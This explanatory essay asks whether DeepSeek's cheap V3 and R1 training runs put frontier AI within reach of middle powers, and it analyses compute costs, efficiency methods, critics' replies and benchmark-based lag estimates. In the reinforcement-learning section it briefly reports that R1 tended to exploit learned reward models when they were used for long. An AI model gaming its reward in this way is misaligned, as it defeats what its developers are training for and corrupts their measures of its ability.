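# Whether DeepSeek showed frontier AI to be within reach of middle powers

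## The claim of January 2025 and what its terms mean

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, in 2023. In December 2024 it released V3, a large language model (a program that learns from a large amount of text and can then write, code and answer questions). On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, the two models came close to the best American ones, and the company put the cost of V3's final training run at under $6 million. Commentators and ministers in several countries soon concluded that states with far less computing power than the United States or China could now build top-tier AI, though they meant different things by this.

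### The release and the reaction

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 that complied with American export rules. It says the main phase of training took less than two months, and it rates V3 as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

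As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the company built R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the base version of V3. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. During this training, an experimental precursor called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) rated R1 "on par with OpenAI-o1", OpenAI's reasoning model, and released it under a licence that lets anyone use it commercially.

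Investors reacted a week later. On 27 January Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, lost $593 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*). Meyer (2025) put the fall across all US stocks at over $1 trillion. President Trump, who had announced a privately funded $500 billion computing project days earlier, called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries".

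Other governments, including South Korea's, were wary of DeepSeek's product but encouraged by its example. Lim (2025), in *South Korea’s government is the latest to block China’s DeepSeek*, reported that South Korea blocked DeepSeek on official devices on 6 February, after Australia and Taiwan had done the same. Two weeks later its acting president, Choi Sang-mok, cited DeepSeek when he pledged full state support for a Korean ChatGPT, according to Mathrubhumi. The Korea Times (2025) reported that same month that the government would buy 30,000 advanced Nvidia chips by 2026, half of them within the year. Shortly before France hosted an international AI summit in Paris, one of the French organisers complained that some players wanted to spread the message "that it is game over" and said the news from China showed otherwise, according to The Irish Times' *Europe tries to close the large gap*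 (2025).

### Who said what about smaller states

The boldest version of the claim appeared within days of R1's release, in The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment*. It argued that advanced AI is no longer reserved for rich players with stockpiles of chips, that no laboratory can keep a lasting lead, and that "more small players and middle powers will be entering the fray" using the training methods DeepSeek had published. Michael Wade, a professor of strategy at the business school IMD, was nearly as emphatic in The National's *Sovereign AI gets push it needs* (2025). "For smaller nations, this changes everything," he wrote, because governments that had thought self-sufficiency in AI unattainable could now consider it. He also conceded that states would remain dependent on one another because data centres are expensive and chip production is spread over several countries.

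On 30 January, India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that at least six Indian developers could produce foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build) within eight to ten months. Aryan (2025), in *India's foundation artificial intelligence model in 8-10 months*, reported his reasoning that efficient algorithms would cut the cost and that India had nearly 15,000 high-end chips, whereas DeepSeek had trained on 2,000.

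Policy institutes were mostly more careful, although their papers open with the same excitement. New America, a Washington think tank, wrote in *DeepSeek's Disruption* (2025) that DeepSeek could open advanced AI to many more countries, including developing ones, "if its approach proves replicable", though efficient computation would not by itself supply good data. The United States Studies Centre, at the University of Sydney, observed that DeepSeek had created a "global perception" of lower barriers to entry. But it thought middle powers like Australia were unlikely to produce the world's most capable models, and advised them to build applications on other people's models.

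European institutes gave similar advice for different reasons. Bruegel's *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025) saw an opening for smaller, specialised models but called the prospects of European foundation models "highly uncertain". Bruegel considered revenue as much of an obstacle as cost, because American technology giants can bundle a model with services they already sell worldwide, while a small European firm has to recover its investment in a market where competition pushes prices down to running costs. Some months later, the EU Institute for Security Studies described a "pluralisation" of AI development and listed the Gulf states, India, South Korea and Japan among the rising players, though none was yet close to rivalling the two leaders. It placed its hopes for Europe in "good enough" models, which do a particular job well without being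 the best available. At Ifri, the French institute of international relations, Pajot (2025), in *A “DeepSeek Moment”?*, expected more opportunities for European firms but thought it foolish to conclude that investment in computing infrastructure no longer mattered.

Opinion writers made the strong claim, that middle powers could now join the front rank, and ministers came close to it. The institutes that examined particular countries made a weaker claim. Both views appeared within South Korea's government. MLex reported that the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, took DeepSeek as encouragement for small products built on Big Tech's models. The acting president, meanwhile, was promising a national rival to ChatGPT.

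### Compute, chips and the difference between a run and a programme

Most of the dispute turns on quantities of computing. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model, in units that go by the name of FLOP. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for every active parameter and every token of training text, which for V3 gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

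AI chips are processors that perform enormous numbers of such operations at the same time. They are often called GPUs (graphics processing units) after their original use. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert a mix of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would give the same performance. Nvidia's older A100 counts as about a third of an H100. The H800 does the relevant arithmetic as fast as the H100 and differs mainly in having slower links to other chips, so DeepSeek's cluster for V3 was equivalent to roughly 2,000 H100s.

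Two developers with equal compute can end up with very different models if they differ in algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Better model designs or training data raise it. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer gains as much from doubling its efficiency as from doubling its chips. One shortcut to efficiency is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation takes little compute, but somebody must already have built the stronger model.

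R1 and V3 are open-weight models, meaning that anyone may download the trained parameters, run them and adapt them. EUISS distinguishes this from full open source because DeepSeek withheld its complete training data and code. Judging whether frontier AI is within reach requires distinguishing between having a model and being able to make one. A ministry that downloads R1 gains its abilities immediately, but not the means to produce a successor.

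A training run uses a computing cluster for some weeks to produce a model, while a research programme is the organisation behind that run, including its staff, data, trial runs and failures. DeepSeek made this distinction itself when it excluded "prior research and ablation experiments" from the cost in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. Ablations are test runs in which engineers remove or change one component to see what it contributes. DeepSeek's training runs also depended on each other. V3 took its two main design features from an earlier model, V2. R1 was built from V3, and the last stage of V3's training used outputs from a model in the R1 series.

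Vaishnaw confused the two when he compared India's whole pool of chips, which the government meant to rent out to startups, universities and students, with the cluster that DeepSeek used for one run. Lee Hwal-seok, chief technology officer of the Korean AI company Upstage, made a more realistic estimate that February, covering a whole programme rather than a single run. He thought that Korean firms could develop models like DeepSeek's if they had 15,000 GPUs and two years of undivided effort, The Asia Business Daily reported. Running without pause, that many chips would deliver over 260 million chip-hours in two years, more than ninety times the 2.8 million of V3's training run.

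### Four meanings of "within reach"

The frontier consists of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. It moves whenever a better model appears, while a fixed capability, such as what the best model could do in January 2025, does not. This movement makes catching up hard, but Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the Paris summit that "The frontier is constantly moving" and that leadership was therefore still open, as recorded in Reuters' *Quotes from EU chief von der Leyen's AI speech at Paris summit*.

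In this debate, a middle power is a state other than the United States or China with substantial wealth, science or industry. The label is loose, covering Australia and the United Arab Emirates as well as India and France, which have nuclear weapons and would object to the term in other settings. A level of AI is within a middle power's reach if developers there could build a model of that level with money, people and chips that the state has or could realistically obtain.

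That leaves open which level of capability is meant and how long the state must maintain it. Let F(t) be the capability of the best model in the world at date t, and S(t) that of the best model the state has built. Then "within reach" can mean any of the following.

| Sense of reach | Condition |
|---|---|
| Late match | S(t) ≥ F(t₀) at some date t after t₀: the state eventually does what the frontier did at t₀ |
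| Steady following | S(t) ≥ F(t − L) at every date: the state stays within a constant lag L of the frontier |
| Single match | S(t) ≥ F(t) at one date: the state draws level once |
| Staying at the frontier | S(t) ≥ F(t) at every date from some point on |

The lag L is the time between the frontier reaching a capability and a follower matching it. A state that stays at the frontier also satisfies the other three conditions, while a state that manages only a late match satisfies none of the others. Steady following and a single match are independent, since a country may trail by a year forever without ever drawing level, or draw level once and then fall behind. The notation also hides the fact that capability is not really one number. The Diplomat went from saying that R1 matched o1 on "a range of math, code, and reasoning tasks" to saying that a Chinese model was now as good as the leading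 American ones, a conclusion that needs evidence about the other tasks.

An example with invented figures shows how much the senses differ. Suppose that in January 2025 the leading firms spend $100 million training their best model, and that they double this sum every year. A middle power spends $25 million on its best model each year. Algorithmic efficiency doubles yearly for everyone, chip prices stay constant, and capability depends only on effective compute. By January 2027 efficiency has quadrupled, so the middle power's $25 million buys what $100 million bought two years before, and its government can fairly claim to have matched the frontier of January 2025.

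The leading firms, however, are by then spending $400 million with the same improved methods, and their advantage in effective compute has grown from fourfold to sixteenfold. Two years later, in January 2029, the state matches the frontier of January 2026, so its lag has grown from two years to three. The state eventually matches every level the leaders reach, so it passes the test of the late match, but it fails the other three. Its lag grows because the leaders keep increasing their spending. If they had held their budget at $100 million, the state would have stayed two years behind, because efficiency gains shared by everyone advance the whole field without closing the gaps within it.

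Lee's estimate for Korea has the same form as the state's success in 2027, because he named a fixed target (models like DeepSeek's) and a date two years away.

### The bargain and the argument

Reach matters for diplomacy because some proposals for governing AI are modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return, they gain access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises promise to negotiate towards disarmament. A compute-based nonproliferation bargain would apply this exchange to AI. States would forgo frontier AI in return for benefits such as use of the leading models, and control and monitoring of AI chips would enforce the promise, much as inspectors track uranium. A typical rule would set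 a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer needs approval or may not train at all. How much a state gives up by joining depends on the frontier premium, the advantage of having the best models over having open or cheap alternatives.

If DeepSeek put frontier AI within reach of middle powers, such a bargain looks very different. The argument goes as follows.

1. DeepSeek reached the frontier.
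2. It did so cheaply.
3. Gains in efficiency will keep making this possible.
4. Middle powers have, or can get, what DeepSeek had.
5. Therefore control of compute cannot hold, and middle powers have a real option to build frontier AI, which they could give up in exchange for something.

An article in The Diplomat already contains much of this argument, including the conclusion that American export controls "no longer have a stranglehold on AI progress". That conclusion was about China, and extending it to Australia or South Korea requires premise 4. The article offers little support for that premise beyond the fact that DeepSeek had published its methods.

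By Pajot's account, DeepSeek had 143 employees, its own data centres and enough money from High-Flyer to do research without chasing profits. Many countries could assemble that much. The United States Studies Centre noted that DeepSeek hired mainly graduates of Chinese universities, and thought Australia's graduates could found successful firms too. But DeepSeek also used Nvidia chips and research published by Meta, and EUISS concluded that it could not have succeeded without American hardware and research. A middle power that buys its chips abroad can reach the frontier only as long as the seller agrees to supply them.

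People disagreed about premise 3 from the start. The Diplomat argued that DeepSeek had shown algorithmic innovation overcoming the scaling laws, the observed patterns in how models improve as developers add compute and data. Bruegel disagreed, arguing that the laws still held when V3 and R1 were counted together as one product. Pajot added that distillation had so far reproduced expensive models cheaply but had not produced any far better than those on the market. If that remains true, efficiency lets developers match frontier models only after a delay, and premise 3 fails for the frontier itself.

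The two halves of the conclusion also differ in how close to the frontier a country must get. Matching it late is enough to undermine a compute threshold, because once a dangerous capability is cheap to reproduce, a developer can build it while staying under the threshold, even in a country that never comes near the frontier. To have a real option to give up, a state must be able to get closer. If it can only reproduce the frontier of two or three years earlier, it gives up little by promising to stay away from the current one, and could hardly ask for much in return. The two halves also conflict in practice, because as frontier AI gets cheaper, a promise to forgo it becomes more valuable but harder to verify by counting chips.

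## What DeepSeek's training run cost and what made it cheap

The belief that DeepSeek worked cheaply is based mostly on one table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, where the company priced V3's training at $5.576 million. The estimate is reasonable, but it covers only the hours DeepSeek's chips spent on the final version of the model. DeepSeek multiplied those hours by $2, its assumed hourly rent for an H800. It did not give similar figures for R1 until September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1*.

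### The arithmetic of the run

Almost all of V3's chip-hours went into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek then trained V3 to handle documents of up to 128,000 tokens, followed by a short post-training stage to teach it to follow instructions and answer questions. Developing R1 required a round of reinforcement learning to produce R1-Zero, a set of worked examples, and more training for R1 itself.

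| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Worked examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| V3 and R1 together | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, spread over the cluster's 2,048 chips, come to just under 57 days. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for 198 hours and R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours. These short runs led to headlines such as CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. But that figure covers only the step from V3 to R1, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* rightly added it to the roughly $6 million for the base model. Even at a rent of $4 per chip-hour,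 V3 would have cost about $11 million, still a small sum for a government.

Anyone can check the chip-hours against V3's training compute, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on its model GPT-3, explains this rule. When a model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations for each one. The rule leaves out the operations that relate tokens to one another, which are typically less than 10% of the total in the models OpenAI analysed. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, also counts only active parameters.

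Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a good comparison because Meta also published its figures. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train it on 15 trillion tokens, about eleven times as many hours as DeepSeek used for V3, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *DeepSeek v3*. At six operations per parameter per token, Llama took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also eleven times V3's compute. The chips in both runs must therefore have averaged about the same speed, roughly 330 trillion operations per second. That is a third of Nvidia's rated speed for the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so DeepSeek's count of hours looks plausible.

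DeepSeek matched Meta's speed per chip, so it used fewer chip-hours because V3 needed less arithmetic. Llama applies all of its 405 billion parameters to every token, while V3 applies 37 billion. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base version still beat Llama's on most benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems, where it scored 61.6% against 49.0%. Llama was slightly ahead on one set of factual questions. Matching Meta's speed was also an achievement, because V3's design makes chips exchange a lot of data and the H800 has slower links.

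### Where the savings came from

V3 has so few active parameters because it is a mixture-of-experts model. In 58 of its 61 layers, most of each layer's parameters are in 257 small networks called experts. One expert processes every token. A router scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token and activates the best eight. This reduces the arithmetic needed to train and run the model. It does not save memory, since the operator has to keep all 671 billion parameters loaded in case the router selects them. DeepSeek's own service ran V3 in units of at least 32 chips for reading prompts and 320 for writing answers.

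Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, so the others learn little and the chips that hold them stand idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to each expert's score and, after every training step, lowers it for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. In a trial with a 229-billion-parameter model, this change raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 40.2 to 46.3, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

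The experts in each layer were spread over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens had to travel between machines. Without further measures, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating. DeepSeek's engineers sent each token to at most four servers and wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets chips send one batch of data while they calculate on another. They also reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processing units for communication. These measures cut the time that expensive chips spent waiting and helped make up for the slower links, but they didn't reduce the number of operations.

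DeepSeek also saved time by using shorter numbers. Developers commonly train large models with 16-bit numbers, but V3 did most of its heavy multiplication with 8 bits, which in theory doubles the speed and also uses less memory. Because 8 bits cover a narrow range, one unusually large value can make all the values that share its scale less precise. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of values its own scale and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. It also had to work around the H800's imprecise addition of 8-bit products, which produced errors of up to nearly 2% in a preliminary test. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training. DeepSeek says it was the first to validate the method on such a large model. However, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for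 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that leading American laboratories had been training in 8 bits for some time.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek had developed for V2, mainly saves memory when the model is in use. As a model generates text, it stores information about every earlier token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new word. The cache grows with the conversation and soon takes up a large share of the chips' memory. MLA stores a compressed version and expands it when needed. With V3's dimensions, an uncompressed design would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer (128 attention heads × 128 numbers × 2), whereas MLA stores 576. Patel and colleagues give a smaller reduction of 93.3%, or about fifteenfold.

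MLA therefore lowered the price DeepSeek charged its users much more than it lowered the $5.576 million training cost. But even the price is poor evidence of low costs, because Patel and colleagues suspected DeepSeek of selling at cost to win market share. They also pointed out that Google released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1 and sold it for less.

Multi-token prediction gets more learning out of the same text. A model normally learns by predicting the next token, and V3 also learned to predict the one after that, through a small extra module. This adds some computation to training, so it is worthwhile only if the model turns out better. In a trial on a 229-billion-parameter model, it raised the HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7 and changed most other scores by two points or less, with MMLU slightly down. After training, DeepSeek can discard the module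 without harming the model, or keep it to predict a token ahead while the main model checks the prediction. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper from the company, reports that this speeds up text generation significantly.

For R1, DeepSeek saved computation and memory in reinforcement learning. The usual method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model alongside the first to estimate how much reward an answer will earn, and that second model is usually about as large as the first. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without it. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward with those of the rest of the group:

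Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ, the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages answers like it. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the other 12 earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

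The rewards cost little to compute because a program could check the answers. In mathematics it compared the final result with the known solution, and in coding it ran the answer against test cases. DeepSeek therefore didn't need a neural network to judge these answers, which would have required retraining and which R1 might have learned to exploit. It did train such networks for helpfulness and other qualities that no simple rule can measure, but used them only in the last 400 steps because longer use made R1 more likely to exploit them. DeepSeek also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where each check takes a long time, and reported that R1 was not a huge improvement on V3 there.

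Reinforcement learning makes the cost of running a model part of the cost of training it, because the model learns from attempts it generates itself. R1-Zero generated more than five million attempts, some tens of thousands of tokens long. MLA and the small number of active parameters made each attempt cheaper, so techniques that had mostly benefited V3's users also reduced the cost of training R1.

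### Costs outside the figure

DeepSeek's total leaves out its trial runs, and even the ones it published used substantial compute. To test its load balancing and multi-token prediction, it trained eight comparison models, which together took about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP by the six-operations formula, or a tenth of V3's final run. The trials of 8-bit training, together with the 16-bit runs for comparison, may have taken nearly as much again. These are only the experiments that went well enough to appear in a technical report. DeepSeek says that V3's final run never had to go back to an earlier point because of a failure, but it does not say how many designs it tried and abandoned before that run. According to Patel and colleagues, MLA alone took a team several months.

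DeepSeek's published costs also leave out some of the work on each model. V3's post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours, but it relied on answers from an internal R1 model, and V3's total does not include the training of that model. Before training R1-Zero, DeepSeek tested its approach on a 30-billion-parameter model using A100 chips, and it has not published how many chip-hours that took.

Salaries would add far more to the cost than the electricity for a few extra trials. Patel and colleagues counted about 150 employees and reported that DeepSeek allegedly offered promising candidates over $1.3 million. Even if the average employee cost $100,000, a year's payroll would be $15 million, nearly three times the price of V3's run. The company also had to collect and clean 14.8 trillion tokens of text and pay people to check some of the examples used in post-training. Some of its web data contained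 answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have benefited from another company's spending, though DeepSeek says it did not include those answers deliberately.

The largest cost left out of the figure is hardware, and only outsiders have estimated it. In January 2025 Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 older A100s in 2021. Patel and colleagues put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. These numbers are uncertain. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates* quoted the same analysis with about $1.3 billion for servers, and many of the chips were probably H20s, which are less efficient for training. The two companies also used their chips for trading and for serving customers, so only part of the cost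 belongs to V3. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* gives a range of estimates for the V3 project, from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. If the count of 50,000 is right, V3 was trained on about 4% of the chips DeepSeek had access to.

### Amodei's reply

In late January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, accepted the $6 million figure for the sake of argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, but denied that it was remarkable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the models that V3 came close to. Amodei pointed out that outsiders can verify V3's size, because the weights are public, but not the number of tokens DeepSeek trained it on.

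His argument depends on falling costs. Better methods and chips make any given level of capability cheaper every year, by a factor he guessed was about four. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote the essay, so an equally good model should by then have cost a quarter to a third as much. He thought V3 was not quite as good as Sonnet and took the difference to be worth another factor of two. On that trend, V3 would have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. He gave Sonnet's cost only as "a few $10M's" and concluded that V3 was on trend at best.

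If Sonnet cost less than about $45 million, which is eight times V3's $5.576 million, then V3 was no cheaper than Amodei's trend predicts. At $30 million, for example, V3 would have been only 5.4 times cheaper. But the factor of eight depends heavily on Amodei's low opinion of V3. If the two models are equally good, the trend predicts a saving of at most fourfold, and V3 was cheaper than predicted if Sonnet cost more than about $22 million, which "a few $10M's" suggests it did. DeepSeek's tests give mixed results on which model is better. V3 scored 39.2% on the AIME competition problems against Sonnet's 16.0%, but Sonnet solved 50.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software repairs, against V3's 42.0%.

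The comparison with Llama, for which both developers published their compute, counts against his argument. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B five months before V3, and V3 did better on most of DeepSeek's tests with an eleventh of the compute. At a fourfold annual rate, five months should have cut the compute needed by less than half. Part of the explanation is that Llama used a lot of compute for what it could do. Meta had kept to a design that uses every parameter on every token, although mixtures of experts had been in the literature for years. V3 was therefore a big advance on the best-known open-weight model, but it may have been an ordinary step for the companies that keep their models closed. Outsiders cannot tell without published compute figures for Sonnet and GPT-4o. Patel and colleagues regarded falling costs as normal in AI but credited DeepSeek with being the first to reach this combination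 of cost and capability.

Amodei leads a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend American export controls on chips, which a cheap Chinese success appeared to discredit. That is a good reason to be cautious about his claims on Sonnet's undisclosed cost and about how far he marked V3 down. There is less reason to doubt his distinction between the cost of one run and a company's total spending, because DeepSeek had made it too. He also argued that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American laboratories. He based this on a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, which he valued at about $1 billion, though he admitted he could not confirm the report. Yet he guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips, and he expected the gap to grow.

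Amodei thought that producing R1 from V3 had probably been very cheap, because this kind of reinforcement learning was so new that a small amount of spending still brought large gains. Patel and colleagues suspected the opposite and took DeepSeek's silence about R1's compute as a sign that it had more chips than it admitted. DeepSeek eventually reported 147,000 chip-hours for R1, about 5% of V3's total. If that figure is accurate, Amodei was right about the cost, and his explanation implies that it would not stay low. He expected several companies to be able to build good reasoning models for a while, until the leaders began spending hundreds of millions of dollars on reinforcement learning too.

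A middle power could afford a run like V3's. It could rent the chips for under $6 million or buy 2,048 of them for about $41 million, at the average of $20,000 a chip that Amodei's estimate implies. It could also skip some of DeepSeek's experiments, since the company has published its methods. But DeepSeek's final run was cheap because the company had already spent far more on finding out what to run. A state that repeated the run would only get another V3, and to build the next model itself it would need its own research programme.

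## How far behind the frontier DeepSeek was and is

In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 was about three months behind OpenAI's best released model. When DeepSeek previewed V4 Pro in April 2026, it estimated that it was three to six months behind the American leaders, while the US government estimated about eight months. Both estimates come from comparing test scores, and they differ mainly because DeepSeek and the government chose different tests.

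### How to measure a lag

Most estimates rely on date matching. The analyst takes the follower's score on a test, looks up when a leading model first scored that high, and counts the time between the two releases:

lag = D − T

Here D is the release date of the follower's model, and T is the earliest date on which any leading model had the same score or a better one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu, or Z.ai, released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, a set of tests combined by the research firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and date matching does not show how long Zhipu would need to reach that score.

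A single test is a poor measure of how far a model lags behind the frontier, because a model can be good at mathematics and bad at repairing software, and because a test no longer separates models once they all score near 100%. Analysts therefore combine many tests into an index. The research institute Epoch AI publishes one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150.

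The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government, borrows from item response theory. Exam designers use this theory to estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI (2026) treats models as the students and assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

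When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so it can compare models that took partly different tests. But the formula gives each model only one ability, and fits badly if a model is strong in one field and weak in another.

The timing of releases also makes the lag hard to measure. Leading models come out every few weeks or months, so a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of them. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that matching the follower with the better of the two makes the lag too short, while matching it with the worse one makes it too long. scaling01 prefers to compare trend lines fitted to each side's scores.

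The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it is shortest when the follower releases a model and then grows until the next release. If a company releases a model every six months and each matches the frontier of four months earlier, its lag ranges from four to ten months and averages seven. Epoch AI calculates a daily average of this kind for China, whereas yaroslavvb measured GLM-5.2 on its release.

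### From R1 to V3.2

Epoch AI gives R1 a score of 139.3 on the ECI. A later Epoch AI table gives 136.6 to o1-mini, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024, and 142.7 to o1, dated 17 December. R1 appeared on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-mini and 34 days after o1. A straight line between the two OpenAI models reaches R1's score in late October, which makes the lag 87 days. The margins of error are wide enough that R1 could have been level with either model.

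DeepSeek's description of R1 as "on par" with o1 was therefore only a little generous. But OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3, in December 2024, and released it the following April. SemiAnalysis was much harsher in hindsight. Its *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That is surely an exaggeration, though DeepSeek itself had reported little progress in software engineering.

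DeepSeek fell further behind during 2025. Its V3.2, released on 1 December, scored 144.6 on the ECI, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored eight months earlier. DeepSeek had gained about five points since R1, while the American frontier was advancing by 14 points a year. Alibaba's Qwen3 had reached 145.3 in July, so DeepSeek no longer had a clear lead within China.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 was more favourable. According to Business Today (2026), it found that R1 had briefly matched the best American system in February 2025 and that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model leading by 2.7% in March 2026. But a small percentage gap can correspond to a long delay. In December 2025 V3.2 was only 6% below Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the ECI, even though Google had passed V3.2's level in the spring.

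### The dispute over V4 Pro

V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token and can take in a million tokens at once. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that V4 Pro, at its maximum reasoning effort, beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It infers from this a lag of about three to six months. The lag may have been slightly shorter, since the two models V4 Pro beat were four to five months old and the two that beat it were about two months old.

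The same document suggests a longer lag for agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. In DeepSeek's internal tests, V4 Pro did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was then almost seven months old, and came close to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months old.

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026, using nine tests in five fields, and published its results on 1 May. In the cyber test, models have to break into deliberately vulnerable programs, and in PortBench they have to rewrite software tools in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles. The two science tests contain questions up to PhD level, and the mathematics problems come from competitions.

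| Test | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 91% | 96% |
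| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Estimated ability | All fields | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

On the ability scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 more than 90%. V4 Pro's overall rating was closest to that of GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model with 749 points, but V4 Pro cost less to run on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared prices. CAISI estimated the lag by fitting the results of 35 models on 16 tests. It concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, and that DeepSeek's own choice of tests made V4 Pro look only two months behind.

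V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by seven percentage points or less on six of the nine tests, and by 33 to 39 on the other three. CAISI kept the PortBench tasks private, and the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish the ARC-AGI-2 questions that CAISI used, so developers had little chance to train on either set. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 most on these two tests, by 16 and 17 points. The cyber gap to GPT-5.5 was wider still, but CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from only some of the tasks.

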